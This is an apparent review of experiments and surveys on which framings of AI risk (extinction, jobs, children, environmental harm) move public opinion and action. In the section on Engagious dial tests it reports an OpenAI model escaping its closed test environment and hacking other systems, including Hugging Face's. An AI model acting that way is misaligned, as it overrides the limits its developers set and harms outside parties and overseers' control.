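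The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Suppose the length of task that an AI system can complete doubles every four months. After three years, or nine doublings, it will be 512 times as long as it was. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same increase every four months will predict a task only 10 times as long, and may find forecasts of superhuman AI absurd. This bias could well make people disbelieve a warning, which is different from avoiding it. It should also weaken warnings of mass unemployment, which depend on the same rapid progress.

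The third reason is the self-reference effect. People remember information better and engage with it more easily when they can connect it to their own lives. Extinction would affect every reader, but nobody has memories of anything like an AI takeover.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that personal experience matters so much for opinions on policy. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later they asked the workers about using AI in government decisions. *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (King's College London, 2026) reports that having an algorithm as a manager hardly changed the workers' views, while factual information about the technology changed them significantly. However, taking orders from an algorithm is a much milder experience than losing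 a job to one.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. Its test measured which messages people preferred but not why.

### Picking the best and worst of four messages

The test took place online on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

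Pollsters call this method best–worst scaling or MaxDiff. Its advantage over a rating scale is that people can't give every message top marks.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 showings, so a participant sees each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appears about 3,543 times. A simple score for a message is

score = (*B* − *W*) / *S*,

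where *B* is how often people picked it as best, *W* is how often they picked it as worst, and *S* is how often they saw it. If everyone chose at random, each message would be best about 886 times and worst about 886 times, and would score 0. A message that people picked as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times would score 710 / 3,543, or 0.20. A theme's score is the average of its three messages.

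Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and people were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as worst. Existential risk had the lowest score. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

These results don't fit very well with the idea that people reject reminders of death. If they did, messages about weapons of mass destruction and about children should have done badly too. Weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind about as readily as extinction does, and people in focus groups connected the subject of children with teenagers who had killed themselves.

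The ranking also can't show whether any message works. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the 18 scores average zero whatever the messages contain. Some theme has to come first and another last, whether all 18 messages would persuade people or none would. The test had no control group, and it didn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion or signed anything.

People can rank messages in the opposite order from how much the messages affect them. Suppose a survey asks Maria which message is most compelling and which is least, among messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction. She picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least, because she can't see what a petition would do about extinction. But she already worried about jobs, so she learns nothing new from that message. From the extinction message, she learns that the heads of AI companies have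 themselves signed a warning, and she is still thinking about it a week later.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Two of the mental health messages averaged about zero, but the third, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored low enough to pull down the theme's average. Different wording might have moved extinction up a place or two, although the researchers found that the theme generally mattered more than the way they presented it.

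The researchers work for organisations involved in campaigning and policy on AI, and they had already concluded from other evidence that extinction was a poor theme, so an independent group should repeat the test. The researchers' focus groups also give a reason not to rely too much on the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

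### Frightening and hopeful articles

An early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021), tested whether messages change opinions of AI. In a nationally representative survey, people who read about AI as a form of social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing robots from films, made no difference by themselves, though they changed the effect of the text. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and its questions were about developing, funding and banning AI in general.

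In a later experiment on warnings of catastrophe, Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group, and the other three each read a version of an article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. The fear version dealt only with the risks. The hope version also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

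The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of those who read the fear article rated existential risk from AI at 7, compared with 2% of the control group (roughly 27 people and 6 people, in groups of about 300). The share of fear article readers who rated it at 1 was a third of the share in the control group. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which probably reduced its effect.

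Johanna also asked about a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for it. Average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. With groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.23 or more, so one article may have increased support slightly more than another.

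People who felt more fear supported the agency more. But believing that regulation would be effective seemed to matter even more, and the hopeful article encouraged that belief more than the fear article did. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among people who read the fear article. People who felt more hopeful supported a pause less, perhaps because someone who thinks others are already solving the problem sees less need to stop.

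This fits the part of Witte's model in which people act on a threat if they believe the remedy works, but not the prediction that fear without a remedy backfires. The fear article had no section on solutions and still increased support for both measures. The hope article also described a possible catastrophe, and then what could prevent it, which is close to what Witte would recommend.

The study gives better evidence that the articles had effects than it does for why. It randomly assigned participants to articles, but it did not randomly assign fear or belief in regulation. Some participants may have said a federal agency would be effective because they already wanted one. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so the articles could have differed in other ways. Johanna urges caution in interpreting the results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

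### Victims and statistics

Another experiment compared stories with statistics. Researchers asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about AI risks, gave them one short text, and asked again. The texts covered facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each had two versions, one describing an individual victim and one giving the scale of the problem in numbers.

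Concern rose after all of the texts, and significantly more after those with a victim. No group read about a different topic, so part of the general rise might have come from answering the same questions twice. The difference between the two versions is more convincing because people were randomly assigned to them. Readers found the stories about victims more vivid, which statistically explained their larger effect.

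The identifiable victim effect has mostly disappeared in large experiments on charity, so this result needs to be replicated. It may hold up better because people can express concern without giving money. The most compelling text was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that described an invented future event rather than something from the news. So a danger that hasn't happened yet can sometimes hold people's attention if a writer shows what it would do to one person. None of the texts was about extinction, and a story about one death may not make people think about everyone dying.

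### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 tested a much longer message. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why he expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end.

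The mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but Kestin and Soares offered only seven ranges to choose from, and these medians are the midpoints of the ranges from 40 to 60% and from 60 to 80%. The 20-point rise means that the middle answer moved up by one range. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

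The rise was largest among newcomers. People who had heard a little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal moved up by 3. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. This could mean that the arguments mainly persuade people who have not heard them before, or that experts had already taken them into account.

The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the Harvard question told people to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies. There was no control group, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced or upset,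 the remaining answers make the event look more persuasive than it was.

Most respondents (93%) already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. But the surveys didn't measure whether anyone did anything afterwards.

### Electricity, emissions and views of AI in general

Among experiments with published figures on messages about nearer harms, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) has the strongest design. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysed the answers of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could save energy and help monitor the environment, others read about its electricity use and emissions, and a control group read nothing.

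The negative text had a large effect on people's beliefs and a small one on their support for regulation. On a scale from −100 to 100, it lowered their rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of 42 in the control group. The second result had a *p*-value of 0.027 in a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

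The positive text raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points and lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, though the drop was not statistically significant. Companies can use such messages too, and one reading of the positive text raised support for a subsidy more than one reading of the negative text raised support for regulation. The comparison is slightly unfair because the positive text was about energy use in buildings, which is also what the subsidy was for.

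The negative text was only about the environment, but it also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points (*p* = 0.001). This is some of the best evidence that worry about a near-term harm can spread to AI as a whole. It doesn't show that people became more worried about extinction or more willing to support rules to prevent it.

### From opinions to petitions

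Most of these studies measured what people think. The largest test of willingness to act is a preregistered British trial that the research organisation Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act with a combined index. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong forum post by a technology founder, describes the results.

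| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Messages about extinction came last again, this time in a randomised trial, so their low rank is less likely to be a product of best–worst questions. Messages about jobs did less well than in the American test. The two studies differ in country and method, but one possible explanation, based on the American focus groups, is that people worry about their jobs without seeing them as a political issue.

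The scores rank the harms but don't measure how much they differed in practice. For example, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it moved a seventh as many people as the environment did. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post gives this figure only for the whole sample. A breakdown by harm would be more useful than the index because it would show how many extra signatures each text produced.

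The trial may also have been too small to distinguish between the harms using signatures alone. The lab planned eight groups in its proposal on the funding site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. If it kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more, such as 25% compared with 33%. The lab also planned to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations, so it has a stake in producing usable advice, though preregistration limits how much that can affect the results.

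Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, while in the Oxford experiment, fear predicted support for rules and for a pause. These findings are compatible, since fear may make people want protection while anger makes them confront whoever is responsible. People can blame a company for a data centre or a biased hiring program, and they can also blame companies for the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers could test whether a message that blames particular companies for taking that risk is more effective than one that only describes the danger.

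People's opinions may be a poor guide to how they act. In experiments on persuasion by AI systems, researchers raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but how much people's attitudes changed did not predict how much their behaviour changed. Giving people more information helped change their attitudes, but there was no sign that it changed their behaviour. The experiments on climate messages found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour.

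The LessWrong post adds a comparison from outside the laboratory. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people joined. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania. The difference is large, but signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day. The town's residents also had a local decision to influence, which the marchers in London did not.

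### Scientists, company heads and a real incident

Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts to either a scientist or a journalist. The choice significantly affected only one of many outcomes, people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge, although campaigners often assume that the right messenger will make a warning more believable. But scientists and journalists are both fairly neutral messengers, and political figures or company heads could have stronger effects because people already have opinions about them.

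In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down to show their reactions. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

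Before the second round in August, more details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped from its closed test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of this incident, which gave people who had dismissed catastrophe as speculation in July a real event to think about. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

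Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizeable, but its test had no control group and changed several things at once. Besides the incident, the second script added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or the choice of participants, could have contributed to the effect. An experiment that added the incident to an otherwise identical script would show whether the incident itself is persuasive.

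If the incident explains the change, it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. People may need evidence that AI can escape control more than a message about a different subject. The American best–worst test took place nine months before the incident, so extinction might rank higher today.

None of this work shows how long the effects last. Researchers surveyed people soon after they read the articles, stories and environmental texts, and the second survey at Harvard took place the same evening. In the large American experiment on climate messages, researchers found no differences between the groups two weeks later.

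### Should campaigns begin with extinction or with nearer harms?

People who want to campaign on nearer harms usually don't deny that AI could cause extinction. They argue that campaigns on jobs, children or data centres can win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. After a teenager's suicide, for example, a legislature might require companies to test their systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. A regulator with the power to demand access to a model could first check it for dangerous advice to children and later for help with making weapons.

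The LessWrong post gives a British precedent for a law expanding beyond the kind of harm that prompted it. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned over the harmful material that Instagram had shown her, and the campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended the act to chatbots and tightened its rules on faked intimate images. But the extensions the post describes all deal with harm to individual users, and none would stop a company from releasing a system that could escape its control.

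The main worry about starting with nearer harms is that legislators will address those and consider the problem solved, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts that this could happen. A campaign about children, for example, might end with age limits on chatbots. San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition is a similarly narrow victory, since it doesn't cover other AI systems. According to Waging Nonviolence (2025), protests about AI so far "remain disparate and localized."

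Extinction messages have the advantage of giving a reason for the rules that catastrophic risk requires. Someone who supports regulation because of electricity bills has no reason to want a pause once the bills come down. The Oxford experiment suggests that a frightening article about catastrophe can increase support for a pause, and nobody has shown that a message about jobs or children does the same. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines do not seem to make people care less about present harms.

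The best message may also depend on the audience. The campaign group ControlAI warned of catastrophe and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A legislator can act on such a warning by drafting a bill, but most members of the public can't do anything comparable. Members of the public who haven't heard the argument before may also react more strongly than those who have, as happened at Harvard.

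Evidence conflicts on whether the public is losing interest in extinction risk. The LessWrong post cites Seismic Foundation research as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which two Seismic staff members helped write, reports that concern has held steady at around 60%.

Engagious recommends using both kinds of message in sequence. Its script starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the escaped model, then to catastrophe, and ends with specific rules. This sequence is plausible, but the firm has not tested the same parts in a different order. Participants in its first round supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI systems off in a crisis.

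That finding could reassure campaigners who prefer to talk about nearer harms, because it suggests that people don't need to fear extinction to support rules meant to prevent it. But most people already support such rules. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that the problem is that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them." If he is right, a message that raises support by a few points matters less than one that moves AI up people's list of priorities. None of the experiments described here reports how its messages changed AI's rank against issues such as healthcare or the cost of living.

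A better experiment would randomly assign participants to read a message about children, a message about extinction, both, or an equally long text about something else. Researchers would then ask whether participants support age limits for chatbots, tests for loss of control, and a pause in AI development, stating a drawback of each. They would also ask participants to rank AI against other issues, offer them a real letter to send, and repeat the questions a month later. If the message about children increased support only for age limits, the worry about starting with nearer harms would be justified. If it also increased support for tests and a pause, campaigners could lead with it without losing much.

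### Which framing did best on each outcome

No framing ranked first on every outcome, and the studies often compared different sets of messages. The environmental experiment, for example, had no message about extinction, and the Oxford experiment had none about nearer harms.

| Outcome | Framing that did best | Study | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fear, ahead of mixed and hopeful articles on catastrophe | Johanna | Moderate: random assignment and a control group, but one article per emotion and many outcomes |
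| Support for a federal AI regulator | Hope, though not significantly ahead of fear | Johanna | Moderate, but too small to detect slight differences between articles |
| Support for environmental rules on AI companies | AI's electricity use and emissions | Brodeur and colleagues | Strong: preregistered, with a control group, but the effect was small and only one kind of harm was tested |
| Support for a pause | Fear | Johanna | Moderate, with no comparison to nearer harms |
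| Willingness to act | Environmental damage, with extinction last | Social Change Lab, as described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | Fairly strong: randomised and preregistered, with a real petition, but the index hides the size of the differences |
| Which message people say would make them act | Jobs, then children, with extinction last | *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Weak as evidence of change: no control group and no measure of what people did |
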